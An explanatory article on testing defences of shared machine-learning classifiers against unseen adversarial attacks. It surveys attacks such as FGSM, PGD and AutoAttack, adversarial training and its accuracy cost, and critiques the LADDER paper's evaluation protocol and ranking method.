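# Testing defences of shared models against unseen attacks, and summarising the results by average rank

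## What is a shared model, and how is it attacked and defended?

A shared model is a trained machine-learning model that people other than its maker can use, through an online service, by downloading it, or as the base of their own model. Research on defending such models mostly concerns image classifiers, which take a picture and return a label such as "cat" or "7". A modern classifier is a neural network, which computes the label through a long series of arithmetic operations. The adjustable numbers in these operations, called parameters, are set by training on labelled pictures.

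*Latent Adversarial Defence with Boundary-guided Generation* (Zhou, Tsang and Yin, 2019) describes a provider who collects data, trains a classifier and shares it with customers through the cloud, much as Amazon and Google do with their image-analysis services. Customers send in pictures that the provider has never seen. Some of these may be adversarial examples, which are inputs that somebody has altered, usually slightly, so that the model misclassifies them. The customer may not notice anything odd, and the provider cannot know in advance which method an attacker will use. Zhou and colleagues therefore want to harden the model against unknown kinds of attack before its release. Zhou, Tsang and Yin's *LADDER* (2022) considers the same setting and proposes training the classifier on pictures altered through its internal features.

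### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

Write f(x) for the label that a classifier f gives to an input x. Zhou and colleagues define an adversarial example x′ by

x′ = x + δ, such that f(x′) ≠ f(x),

where δ, the perturbation, is the list of changes to the pixel values and has to be small. The formula leaves open how small. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, give a stricter definition. They start from an input that the model classifies correctly and fix a distance measure and a budget ε. The altered input counts only if the model gets it wrong, if it lies within ε of the original, and if it is still a valid image, with every pixel value between 0 and 1.

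The two most widely used measures of how much an attack changes an image are the L-infinity and L2 distances. The L-infinity distance is the largest change to any single pixel value. The L2 distance is the straight-line length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. If every pixel in a four-pixel image shifts by 0.03, up or down, the L-infinity distance is 0.03 and the L2 distance is √(4 × 0.03²) = 0.06. If only one pixel shifts, by 0.06, the L2 distance is still 0.06, but the L-infinity distance doubles to 0.06. An L-infinity budget of 8/255 (about 0.031) would therefore allow the first change and forbid the second.

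That budget of 8/255 is the usual one for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images in ten classes. The usual L2 budget is 0.5. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so shifting every one by 8/255 produces an L2 distance of about 1.74, well over 0.5. The two budgets allow different sets of altered images, so a model that withstands one set may fail on the other.

Changes this slight can flip a label because they add up. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) considers a weighted sum of n inputs whose weights have average size m. If the attacker moves every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum grows by εmn. With 3,072 inputs, an average weight size of 0.1 and ε = 8/255, each input contributes about 0.003 on average and the total shift is about 9.6. Adding more inputs increases the effect on the sum without increasing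 the L-infinity distance.

Clean accuracy, which many papers call standard accuracy, is the share of unaltered test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack. Ideally, robust accuracy would count only the inputs that the model classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget, but Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) point out in *RobustBench* that computing this exactly is in general intractable. Testing with a particular attack gives only an upper bound on this ideal figure, since a better attack might find more errors.

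### What the attacker has to work with

A white-box attack uses the target model's parameters. The attacker can use them to compute a gradient, which shows for each pixel whether raising its value would increase or decrease the model's error, and by how much. A black-box attack does not use the parameters, and there are two main ways to make one.

In a transfer attack, the attacker creates adversarial examples on a surrogate model, which is another network they can access, and applies them to the target. This often works. Goodfellow and colleagues note that models with different designs, trained on different parts of the data, frequently misclassify the same adversarial examples.

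In a query attack, the attacker sends inputs to the target model itself and uses its answers to choose the next input. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, call such a target an "oracle" and compare the method to a chosen-plaintext attack in cryptography, where the code-breaker picks the messages to encrypt. But the survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defences* (2018) observes that making many queries makes the attack easy to detect.

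### Six attacks

Six attacks recur in the tests of defences for shared models, including LADDER's. The oldest, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), comes from Goodfellow and colleagues. It computes the gradient once and moves every pixel by the full budget in whichever direction increases the error:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)),

where L is the loss (a measure of the model's error), θ stands for the parameters and y is the correct label. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, one of their networks misclassified 89.4% of the images altered this way, with a generous budget of 0.25.

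Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller FGSM steps. If a step takes the image outside the budget, PGD moves it back inside before the next one. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) start PGD from a random point near the original image and argue that it is about as strong as an attack using only gradients can be.

The Jacobian saliency map attack (JSMA), from Papernot and colleagues, changes few pixels. It calculates how each output score responds to each input pixel, ranks the pixels by how far they would push the image towards a label the attacker chooses, and changes the highest-ranked ones. On handwritten digits, it succeeded 97% of the time and changed 4.02% of the pixels on average.

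Carlini and Wagner's attack (CW), from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), looks for the smallest change that produces the label the attacker wants. The CW loss is the highest score among the wrong classes minus the score of the right class. It is positive when the model is wrong, so it tracks the model's decision directly.

Song and colleagues, in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (2018), generate adversarial images without starting from an existing picture. Their generative network turns random noise into an image of a requested class, and they search for noise whose image fools the target model while a second classifier still recognises the requested class. The second classifier's agreement does not guarantee a realistic image, as *AT-GAN* (2019) notes, so people need to check the results.

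AutoAttack, from Croce and Hein, combines four attacks and leaves the user no settings to tune:

- APGD-CE, a version of PGD that halves its step size when progress stalls, with the usual cross-entropy loss;
- APGD-DLR, the same procedure with a loss that stays the same if all the model's scores are multiplied by a constant (very large scores can shrink the ordinary gradient to zero and make PGD fail);
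- FAB, which searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label;
- Square Attack, a query attack with 5,000 queries per image and no gradients.

The four attacks run in sequence, each only on the images that the model still classifies correctly after the earlier ones. Croce and Hein tried the combination on more than 50 published models, and for 13 of them robust accuracy was more than 10% lower than the original papers had reported.

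### Adversarial training

The most successful defence so far is adversarial training, which means training a model on adversarial examples as well as, or instead of, ordinary ones. Mądry and colleagues write it as a problem with a maximum inside a minimum:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Here S is the set of perturbations within the budget and E is the average over the data. The attacker solves the inner part by finding the perturbation that raises the loss most, and the trainer solves the outer part by choosing parameters that keep the loss low even under that perturbation. In practice, the trainer runs PGD on each batch of images against the current parameters, then adjusts the parameters so that the model labels the altered images correctly. Goodfellow and colleagues had used a method that needs less computation, in which clean images and FGSM examples each contribute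 half of the loss. LADDER keeps that mixture but replaces the FGSM examples with its own.

If the inner loss were close to zero everywhere, no perturbation in S could fool the model. But PGD only approximates the inner maximum, and the guarantee covers only perturbations in S. An attack that changes a handful of pixels by a large amount falls outside an L-infinity budget of 8/255, as do Song and colleagues' generated pictures, which are not altered versions of an original. Robustness also depends on the attack used in training. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on FGSM examples with a large budget became robust to those examples but had no robustness against PGD.

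Their own CIFAR-10 network, trained with seven-step PGD, shows how much accuracy under attack depends on the attacker's access. Its accuracy was 87.3% on clean images and 50.0% under a white-box attack with seven-step PGD. With the same algorithm and budget, accuracy was 64.2% when the adversarial examples came from an independently trained copy of the network, and 86.0% when they came from a copy with no adversarial training.

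### The price in clean accuracy

The same network, trained on ordinary images alone, reached 95.2% on clean inputs. Adversarial training had cost it about eight points.

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, argue that such a loss can be unavoidable, and they construct an artificial problem in which it provably is. Each example has a label, +1 or −1, and one strong feature that matches the label 95% of the time. It also has many weak features, each a noisy number whose average is shifted towards the label by a tiny amount, η. One weak feature is almost useless alone, but the average of all of them predicts the label more than 99% of the time, so ordinary training will rely on them. An attacker who can change every feature by 2η can shift the weak features' averages to η away from the label instead, and the accuracy of a classifier that uses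 only those features then drops below 1%. The change is too small to reverse the strong feature, which has size 1.

They derive from this that when the strong feature is right with probability p, any classifier with clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ (δ is now the clean error rate) has robust accuracy of at most δ·p/(1 − p). With p = 0.95, the factor p/(1 − p) is 19, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy at most 76%. Using the strong feature alone gives 95% clean and robust accuracy. More data would not remove this trade-off, because it comes from the data distribution itself.

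On real data, Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training could even raise clean accuracy when there were few training examples, most clearly on MNIST. As the training set grew, this benefit shrank, and adversarial training then lowered clean accuracy.

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, turned the conflict into something a trainer can adjust. They split the robust error into two parts: the natural error, meaning the inputs that the model gets wrong anyway, and the boundary error, meaning the inputs that it gets right but that lie within ε of the line where its answer changes. Their method, TRADES, has one loss term for each. The first penalises wrong answers on clean images. The second penalises any difference between the model's output on a clean image and its output on the worst nearby perturbation, and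 a weight, written 1/λ, sets how much this second term counts. Raising the weight had the following effect under white-box PGD:

| Weight 1/λ | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 robust | MNIST clean | MNIST robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% | 99.41% | 91.09% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% | 99.28% | 94.75% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% | 99.16% | 95.65% |

On CIFAR-10, the trainer loses nearly ten points of clean accuracy and gains 24 points of robustness. On the digits, which are easier to classify, the loss in clean accuracy is a quarter of a point.

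Researchers disagree about whether robust models must always lose some accuracy. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured how far apart the classes are in four image datasets. In CIFAR-10, the two closest training images with different labels are 0.212 apart in L-infinity distance, almost seven times the usual perturbation budget. If classes are at least 2r apart, assigning each picture to the nearest class gives the right answer for every perturbation smaller than r, because the altered picture is still closer to its own class than to any other. An accurate and robust classifier therefore exists for such data, and Yang and colleagues blame the trade-off on current training methods, which generalise poorly from training images to new ones. However, their proof assumes that the distance to each whole class is known, and a trainer has only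 a sample. Tsipras and colleagues had already accepted that such classifiers might exist for a given benchmark, but argued that part of a model's accuracy may still come from fragile features. Neither side disputes that current methods for making models robust reduce accuracy.

All robust accuracies on RobustBench, the public leaderboard that Croce and colleagues run, come from white-box evaluations, a harsher test than a provider with secret parameters would face. In April 2026 the top CIFAR-10 entry for an L-infinity budget of 8/255 had 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy, a gap of 20 points. The undefended model on the same list had 94.78% clean and 0.0% robust accuracy. The two models' clean accuracies differ by only about one point, but this difference doesn't isolate the effect of robustness, because the top entry is a much larger network trained with 300 million extra synthetic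 images.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 models from the leaderboard with undefended ones more fairly. On the same CIFAR-10 list, the defended models trailed the best undefended model by an average of 12.0 points of clean accuracy. Part of that gap reflects older or weaker designs. For the 41 models where Bunzel could find an undefended network of exactly the same design, the average loss was 7.9 points, close to what Mądry and colleagues had seen in 2017. The ten most robust models trailed the best undefended one by 5.9 points. Both gaps are wider on harder data such as CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. There, the ten most robust models trailed the best undefended one by 21.2 points, and the top entry on RobustBench reached 75.22% clean and 42.67% robust accuracy.

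## How is a test against unseen attacks set up?

In a test against unseen attacks, researchers train each defence on one kind of adversarial example and measure its accuracy on other kinds. Zhou and colleagues evaluated LADDER this way in 2022. For each of four image datasets they chose one network design, trained several versions of it, and ran every version on clean test images and on examples from the six attacks described above. The datasets and networks were:

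- MNIST, the grey handwritten digits, with LeNet, a small early network;
- SVHN, colour photographs of house numbers, with a shallow VGG network (a plain stack of image-filtering layers);
- CelebA, photographs of faces, with a deeper VGG network that decides whether the person is smiling;
- CIFAR-10, with the 18-layer network ResNet18.

### The grid and its gaps

On every dataset, the comparison includes the undefended model, five rivals and LADDER. Each rival is the same network after adversarial training on examples from a single attack: FGSM, JSMA, PGD, CW or Song and colleagues' generative method. Zhou and colleagues also test altered versions of LADDER to find out which parts of the method matter. On SVHN, the accuracies in per cent were:

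| Model | Clean | FGSM | JSMA | PGD | CW | Song | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 93.85 | 25.00 | 34.04 | 17.16 | 86.78 | 99.42 | 54.62 |
| FGSM-trained | 88.66 | – | 37.49 | 20.62 | 83.07 | 97.51 | 66.36 |
| JSMA-trained | 91.04 | 28.40 | – | 19.60 | 86.22 | 98.69 | 61.80 |
| PGD-trained | 87.75 | 34.20 | 42.18 | – | 85.96 | 96.69 | 73.18 |
| CW-trained | 91.11 | 23.60 | 37.64 | 18.11 | – | 98.16 | 63.42 |
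| Song-trained | 93.53 | 28.00 | 33.91 | 17.18 | 87.29 | – | 56.27 |
| LADDER_cavRandom | 91.55 | 24.80 | 36.96 | 14.78 | 84.93 | 98.72 | 50.78 |
| LADDER_Random | 90.12 | 21.00 | 35.69 | 16.42 | 83.96 | 98.33 | 53.87 |
| LADDER | 91.71 | 26.80 | 37.29 | 16.82 | 86.42 | 98.96 | 62.00 |

The dashes mark withheld cells, where a result is left out because the defence was trained on that attack. Each rival therefore has six results, while LADDER, its variants and the undefended model have seven. A high score in a withheld cell would be little evidence of robustness to other attacks, as Mądry and colleagues found with their FGSM-trained networks. Including these results would also give each rival one flattering score and LADDER none, since the grid has no column of LADDER-made examples. No model in the grid trained on AutoAttack, so that column is complete.

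This rule distinguishes attacks by name. PGD consists of small FGSM steps, and AutoAttack includes two versions of PGD, so the attacks in both columns are closely related to the one the PGD-trained model was trained on. A stricter protocol holds out a whole family of attacks. *NeuroTrace* (2026) trains a detector for adversarial examples only on white-box attacks and tests it on black-box ones, then does the reverse. In another test, the detector is trained on a mixture of all the attacks and tested on each separately. The paper does not call that result "attack-agnostic", because the detector has already seen every attack.

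Zhou and colleagues do not always apply their own rule. When they compare LADDER with TRADES outside the ranking, they include the FGSM results even though they trained TRADES on FGSM examples. They count LADDER as more accurate in 18 of 28 comparisons. Recounting their table without the FGSM column gives 16 of 24, so the exception hardly changes the outcome.

### How LADDER makes its training examples

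LADDER changes the latent features, which are the numbers that a network's last layer turns into a label, whereas most attacks change pixels directly. LeNet has 500 of these features for each digit. Zhou and colleagues expect changing them to produce more varied and less noisy pictures, which should do less damage to clean accuracy.

The method starts from a trained classifier and has four steps:

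1. Train a generator, a second network that reconstructs each image from its latent features.
2. Train a linear support vector machine (SVM) on the features of 400 samples. An SVM finds the flat boundary that leaves the widest gap between two classes. The direction at right angles to this boundary, its normal **d**, is the shortest way across.
3. Move an image's features **z** along the normal, to **z** + ε**βd**. The weights **β**, which the SVM learns through an added attention layer, control how far each feature moves.
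4. Feed the new features to the generator, which turns them into a picture. The picture keeps the original image's label.

The classifier then trains on both kinds of picture, with the loss

J̃ = α · J(θ; x, y) + (1 − α) · J(θ; Ĝ(**z** + ε**βd**), y),

where J is the ordinary classification loss, Ĝ is the generator and α is usually 0.5, which gives clean and generated pictures equal weight.

Here ε is a distance in feature space and does not limit how much the pixels change. A large ε can change a picture so much that its label becomes doubtful. In one series, a handwritten 2 gradually becomes a 3, and Zhou and colleagues find the pictures at ε = 7 and ε = 9 ambiguous even for people. They consider such borderline pictures useful for training. On MNIST, varying ε between 0.1 and 20 changed clean accuracy by at most 1.56 points, so the classifier tolerated some doubtful labels.

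Two altered versions test whether the direction matters. LADDER_cavRandom adds random noise to the normal, and LADDER_Random replaces the normal with a random direction. LADDER-GAN keeps the normal but trains the generator against another network, which is trained to distinguish generated images from real ones. Zhou and colleagues report LADDER-GAN only for CelebA and CIFAR-10, where convincing images are harder to generate, and they leave the two random versions out of the CIFAR-10 comparison.

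### The reported ranks

To summarise each grid, Zhou and colleagues rank the models in every column and average each model's ranks, so that lower is better:

| Model | SVHN | MNIST | CelebA | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 4.00 | 3.57 | 5.43 | 4.57 |
| FGSM-trained | 4.83 | 6.50 | 7.67 | 4.83 |
| JSMA-trained | 3.83 | 4.17 | 5.50 | 2.17 |
| PGD-trained | 4.17 | 7.00 | 6.00 | 4.17 |
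| CW-trained | 4.33 | 3.17 | 5.67 | 2.17 |
| Song-trained | 4.00 | 6.00 | 3.50 | 7.33 |
| LADDER_cavRandom | 5.86 | 5.00 | 5.43 | – |
| LADDER_Random | 6.86 | 3.29 | 4.71 | – |
| LADDER-GAN | – | – | 4.71 | 3.86 |
| LADDER | 3.71 | 3.29 | 3.29 | 4.00 |

LADDER comes first on SVHN and CelebA, ties for second on MNIST and comes fourth on CIFAR-10. Zhou and colleagues attribute the CIFAR-10 result to the difficulty of generating natural images.

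They also take LADDER's lead over its random versions on SVHN as proof that the normal is necessary. The MNIST results don't support this. LADDER_Random, which moves features in a random direction, has the same average rank as LADDER on MNIST and is more accurate against both FGSM (64.4% vs 55.8%) and PGD (56.87% vs 49.2%).

### Attack strength and targets

Zhou and colleagues set the FGSM and PGD perturbation to 0.3 for all four datasets. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this is almost ten times the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255, and more than the distance of 0.212 that Yang and colleagues measured between the two closest CIFAR-10 training images with different labels. A change of that size can turn an image into one with a different correct label, so some errors under such an attack may not reflect a weakness in the model.

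A large budget can also make attacks look more transferable than they are. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) prepared attacks on an ordinary ResNet-50 and applied them to three other undefended networks. With an L-infinity budget of 16/255, their strongest attack succeeded 71.9% of the time on average. With 4/255 it succeeded 14.3% of the time, though it still fooled the ResNet-50 on 96.4% of the images. They recommend the smaller budget because heavy distortion can lower accuracy on many networks that share no particular weakness.

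The attacker's goal matters about as much. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives the label the attacker chose beforehand. When Wang and colleagues required a chosen label at the larger budget, the same attack's success rate fell from 71.9% to 11.7%. LADDER uses targeted versions of JSMA and CW and untargeted versions of the other attacks, but its accuracy figures count any wrong label as an error. A targeted example that misses its target may still cause an error, so it is hard to predict how much targeting affects those figures. The distinction disappears on CelebA, where faces are classified as smiling or not smiling, because each face has only one wrong label.

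The undefended model's accuracy under an attack indicates whether the attack is strong enough to test a defence. On MNIST, the undefended model reached 99.13% on clean images, 99.09% under CW and 99.56% under AutoAttack, so a defence had almost no room to improve accuracy under either attack. Yet both count as much in the average rank as PGD, under which the undefended model reached only 29.93%.

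### Which model did the attacks target?

A transfer attack is prepared on a surrogate model, and the choice of surrogate can greatly change how often the attack succeeds. In Wang and colleagues' test at 16/255, ordinary PGD succeeded only 6.2% of the time when prepared on the undefended ResNet-50. When prepared on an adversarially trained Swin-B, it succeeded 78.5% of the time against undefended networks.

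In the LADDER paper, Zhou and colleagues state that they generated the test examples without access to the trained models, but they do not name the surrogate. There is a partial answer in their 2019 paper, which introduced Latent Adversarial Defence (LAD), an earlier form of LADDER with the same generator, SVM and loss. They made LAD's "unknown" test examples on a separate network, which they call "black CNN" for the digits and "black CelebACNN" for the faces, but they do not describe its design.

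LADDER's tests probably reused many of these examples. Both papers report the undefended model's accuracy under these attacks, and eight of the ten comparable figures match to the last digit, including 17.16% under PGD on SVHN and 13.90% under PGD on CelebA. Newly made examples would be unlikely to produce so many exact matches. This inference does not extend to CIFAR-10 or AutoAttack, which the 2019 paper does not cover.

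One of the two mismatches is FGSM on MNIST, where the undefended model's accuracy went from 41.71% to 46.6%. The number of test images may have changed. Zhou and colleagues used 4,500 FGSM examples for LAD, but every FGSM accuracy in LADDER's MNIST and SVHN grids is a multiple of 0.2, as it would be with 500 images. With 500 images, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 2.2 points, and LADDER's 55.8% on MNIST would mean it classified one more image correctly than the Song-trained model and five more than LADDER_cavRandom.

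### Were the rivals trained fairly?

Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training makes new PGD examples at every step, but the rival defences in LADDER's tables appear to have used a fixed set. Zhou and colleagues report using 4,500 examples for MNIST and SVHN, 2,000 for CelebA and 50,000 for CIFAR-10. In a separate CelebA experiment, they vary the number from 100 to 2,000. These totals are consistent with making the examples before training, and in the LAD paper Zhou and colleagues describe doing this, fine-tuning each rival on a ready-made set from one attack.

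If a rival method trained on MNIST used LADDER's setting of 100 epochs, or passes through the data, it would see the same 4,500 altered digits 100 times. Making a new adversarial example from each of MNIST's 60,000 training images in every epoch would produce six million examples. These would also target the network's current weaknesses, whereas the fixed set targets only those it had at the start. As training changes the network's parameters, the fixed examples may stop being adversarial, and new weaknesses may appear that they don't cover.

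Rivas and Frank (2026), in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, compared the two procedures on census records, where the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They attacked each trained model directly with PGD, altering only numerical entries such as age and working hours. The table gives balanced accuracy, the mean of the accuracies on the two income groups, for a small neural network:

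| Training | No attack | Strength 0.1 | Strength 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.27% | not given here | 62.75% |
| Fixed stock of PGD examples | 78.61% | 34.12% | 4.45% |
| Fresh PGD examples | 77.53% | 76.61% | 74.20% |

At strength 0.3, the network trained on the fixed stock did far worse than one with no adversarial training. Rivas and Frank kept only average results for the fixed-stock models, and they tested white-box attacks on tabular data, so the size of the gap may differ on LADDER's images.

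The evidence is less one-sided for black-box attacks. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) adds adversarial examples from fixed, already trained networks to the training data. A model trained only against its own one-step attacks can learn to make those attacks fail without becoming robust, but it can't influence how other networks' examples are generated. *A Direct Approach to Robust Deep Learning Using Adversarial Networks* (2019) compared this method with training against an attacker that keeps adapting. Training against the adapting attacker gave better results on MNIST, but the paper reaches no definitive conclusion about which approach is better against black-box attacks in general.

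Zhou and colleagues list the same number of epochs and the same optimiser settings for every method on a given dataset, so LADDER's comparison is fair in that respect. It therefore gives some evidence about which ready-made pictures are most useful to add to the training data. But the PGD-trained method in the comparison is probably not the defence that Mądry and colleagues proposed, so ranking above it does not show that LADDER would outperform theirs.

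The perturbation of 0.3 may have put some rival defences at a further disadvantage. On CIFAR-10, the FGSM-trained model had a clean accuracy of 67.21%, almost 22 points below the undefended model. Training with a smaller perturbation might have reduced its accuracy less. The Song-trained model did even worse, with 48.66% on clean images and between 8.87% and 11.01% under FGSM, PGD, CW and AutoAttack. Random guessing among ten classes would score about 10%, so this model was easy to beat.

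### What to decide before testing

A protocol should settle in advance which images a defence may train on. In the LAD paper, Zhou and colleagues made the training examples from test images, and clean accuracy on CelebA rose from 91.40% to 99.85%. Much of the gain probably came from training the model on altered copies of the pictures it then had to classify. Three years later, LADDER's clean accuracy on CelebA was 91.95%.

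The value of ε also changed between LAD tables. On SVHN, the best clean accuracy came from a model with ε = 0.05, the results against attacks on the network itself came from a model with ε = 0.5, and the results against unknown attacks came from a model with ε = 2.0. A provider can release only one of these models, and the tables do not show how any single model performs on all three tests.

Anyone designing a test against unseen attacks therefore has to fix at least the following before seeing results:

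- Which surrogates to use. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* tests on examples from separate networks that played no part in training. Cox and Bunzel (2025), in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, argue that no test can cover every possible transfer attack, and propose choosing some surrogates whose internal features resemble the target's and some whose features do not.
- The budget, distance measure and goal of each attack, with a budget suited to each dataset.
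- Which images to test on, and how many. Wang and colleagues use 500 images that every model in the comparison classifies correctly before the attack, so that ordinary mistakes do not count as successful attacks.
- How to train the rivals, including whether they get fresh examples and who chooses their settings. Settings should come from separate validation images, and one trained model should supply all the results in its row.
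- Which results to withhold, and whether training on one attack also rules out its close relatives.
- How to combine the results. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* reports each model's worst error rate over 20 black-box attacks, whereas LADDER's average rank lets a good result in one column make up for a bad one in another.

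## What does the attacker know once a model has been shared?

Which surrogates and attacks a test should include depends on what an attacker can obtain, and this varies with how the provider shares the model. Zhou and colleagues assume that the attacker knows neither the model's structure (the type and arrangement of its layers) nor its parameters. They count both online and offline services as model sharing. Several common forms of sharing give the attacker more than this:

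| Form of sharing | What the attacker holds | Test that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Online service | The service's answers, up to some limit | Transfer attacks, and query attacks within that limit |
| Downloadable model | The structure and all parameters | White-box attacks |
| Private model fine-tuned from a public one | The public model's parameters, perhaps some data for the same task | Attacks prepared on the public model |
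| Separate copies for different buyers | Answers from one or more copies | Examples made on one copy, or on several together, and tried on another |
| Federated learning | Part of the training data, and usually the current parameters | White-box attacks, or transfer attacks from a surrogate trained on participants' data if the software hides the parameters |

### Online services and downloads

An online service returns only a label, sometimes with a score for each class, while the model's structure and parameters stay on the provider's server. But an attacker can also be a customer, so a realistic test includes query attacks. It is hard to decide how many queries to allow, since providers can charge for them and watch for suspicious patterns. *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks by Distributing Different Copies to Different Buyers* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2021) treats about a million queries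 as feasible.

LADDER's tests do not cover attackers with access to the trained models, because Zhou and colleagues made all their test examples without such access. AutoAttack includes a query attack, but its queries must have gone to some other network.

An attacker who downloads a shared model has full access to it. The largest public collection of such models is Hugging Face, a website where anyone can publish a model for others to use. In *Adversarial Robustness of Open-source Text Classification Models and Fine-Tuning Chains*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2024) collected the details of 45,688 text classifiers from the site. The 20 most popular accounted for 86.10% of downloads in a month. An attacker who studies one of these popular models can therefore prepare examples against many users at once.

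Qin and colleagues attacked 20 of the models with six methods, which misspell words, replace them with synonyms or rephrase whole sentences. The attacks succeeded 52.70% of the time on average, ranging from 30% to 78% depending on the model.

### Private models built on public ones

Many providers start with a public model, called a backbone, that already turns images or text into useful features. They then fine-tune it, which means they continue training it on their own data. Some train only new final layers and leave the backbone unchanged, while others adjust all the parameters. The provider may keep the finished model private, but anyone can download the backbone.

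The attacker still has to find out which backbone the shared model was built on. On Hugging Face this is often easy, because 64.66% of the text classifiers came with the name of their backbone. Without a name, the attacker can guess, because the ten most popular backbones accounted for 30.93% of the reuse that Qin and colleagues traced.

Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*, measured how much an attacker gains from knowing the backbone. They trained 352 image classifiers from 21 public backbones on four datasets. For each classifier, they added one or three new layers to the backbone and adjusted either all the parameters or only the new layers. They then attacked each classifier with examples prepared on the others that shared its backbone, making about 20,000 comparisons.

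They also designed an attack that uses only the backbone. It works like PGD, but the attacker has no final layers with which to compute a classification loss. The attack instead maximises

1 − cos(B(x), B(x′)),

where B(x) stands for the backbone's features for the original image, B(x′) for those of the altered one, and cos is the cosine of the angle between these two lists of numbers. The loss is 0 when the features point in the same direction and grows as the attack turns them away from each other. The attacker does not need to know the target's task, its classes or its training data.

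On average, this simple attack was nearly as strong as a white-box attack and stronger than almost all the attacks from fine-tuned surrogates. Those surrogates did worst when the attacker was wrong about whether the target's owner had adjusted all the parameters. A wrong guess about the dataset mattered less, and the number of new layers hardly mattered. When the owner had adjusted all the parameters, attacks from surrogates were much weaker, whatever else the attacker knew.

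Arakelyan and colleagues report that the backbone attack outperforms a strong query attack, but they allowed the query attack only 10 queries per image, while AutoAttack gives the same method 5,000. They also conclude that knowing the backbone's parameters helps an attacker at least as much as knowing everything about the target's training except its final parameters. However, they fine-tuned the surrogates for this test from the same backbone as the targets, so both attackers had the backbone. The result shows that the training details add little once an attacker has the backbone.

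The weakness extends beyond classifiers. *As Firm As Their Foundations* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2024) studies systems built on CLIP, a public model trained to match images with captions. The attacker can neither query the target system nor see its parameters. The attack alters an image, within an L-infinity budget of 8/255, so that each patch's features turn away from their original direction in every layer of CLIP's image encoder. The altered images disrupted more than 20 systems that outline objects, detect them, write captions or answer questions about images.

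The attacker did not need to know which version of CLIP's encoder the target used. For three systems that outline objects, the scores below measure the overlap between the predicted and true regions, where 100 is perfect:

| Target (its encoder) | Clean images | Attack made on ViT-B | Attack made on ConvNeXt-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAN (ViT-B) | 54.07 | 6.13 | 30.81 |
| ZegFormer (ViT-B) | 41.27 | 9.05 | 7.64 |
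| FC-CLIP (ConvNeXt-L) | 56.99 | 24.80 | 0.93 |

ZegFormer did slightly worse under the attack made on the encoder it doesn't use. Hu and colleagues also prepared attacks on encoders with the same design that had been trained to classify images instead of matching them with captions, and these transferred much less well. The shared vulnerability therefore seems to come largely from CLIP's training. Systems that answer questions about images held up best, keeping 67% of their clean performance on average under the same method, possibly because they can guess some answers from the wording of the question.

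*SW-ProxyCE* (Cong, Liu and Wu, 2026) shows most clearly how far fine-tuning removes the weakness. It tests attacks on private classifiers built on public encoders for electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. The classifiers recognise imagined movements, emotions or seizures. The attacker cannot query them but has 20 labelled recordings per class. The attacker averages the encoder's features over these recordings to get a typical point for each class. A single FGSM step then moves a new recording's features away from the point for its own class and towards the others.

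Across 36 combinations of encoder, task, training method and data split, balanced accuracy fell by an average of 22.90 points. It fell by 31.78 points where only a new final layer had been trained and by 14.02 points after full fine-tuning. The protection from full fine-tuning varied a lot. In one test on imagined movements, the accuracy of classifiers built on the CBraMod encoder fell from 50.20% to 1.39% with only a new final layer, but from 56.35% to 49.01% after full fine-tuning. With the LaBraM encoder, accuracy fell from 49.80% to 4.56% even after full fine-tuning.

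Most of the attack's effect came from the labelled recordings. An attack that only pushed the features away from their original values, much like Arakelyan and colleagues' backbone attack, lowered balanced accuracy by 5.93 points. A public EEG encoder was therefore far more dangerous when the attacker also had some data for the task. In the main tests, the labelled recordings came from the same dataset as the ones under attack, which helps the attacker. In a further test on imagined movements, Cong and colleagues took 74 recordings per class from a different public dataset, and balanced accuracy still fell by 6.6 to 32.4 points for the three general-purpose encoders.

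Qin and colleagues compared ten pairs of public text models, each an original and a version fine-tuned from it. Of the samples that succeeded against the original, 78.57% also succeeded against the fine-tuned version, according to the paper's results section (its introduction gives 71.3%). The fine-tuned version was easier to attack than the original in the eight pairs based on a design called BERT, by 16.84 points on average, but harder to attack in the two pairs based on another design, Electra.

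These figures are weaker evidence of inheritance than they look. Attacks on the 20 models succeeded about half the time, so many samples would carry over even between unrelated models, and the paper includes no unrelated pairs for comparison. All the test texts were English film and product reviews, but the pairs include models for Japanese and Malay, so some errors may come from this mismatch.

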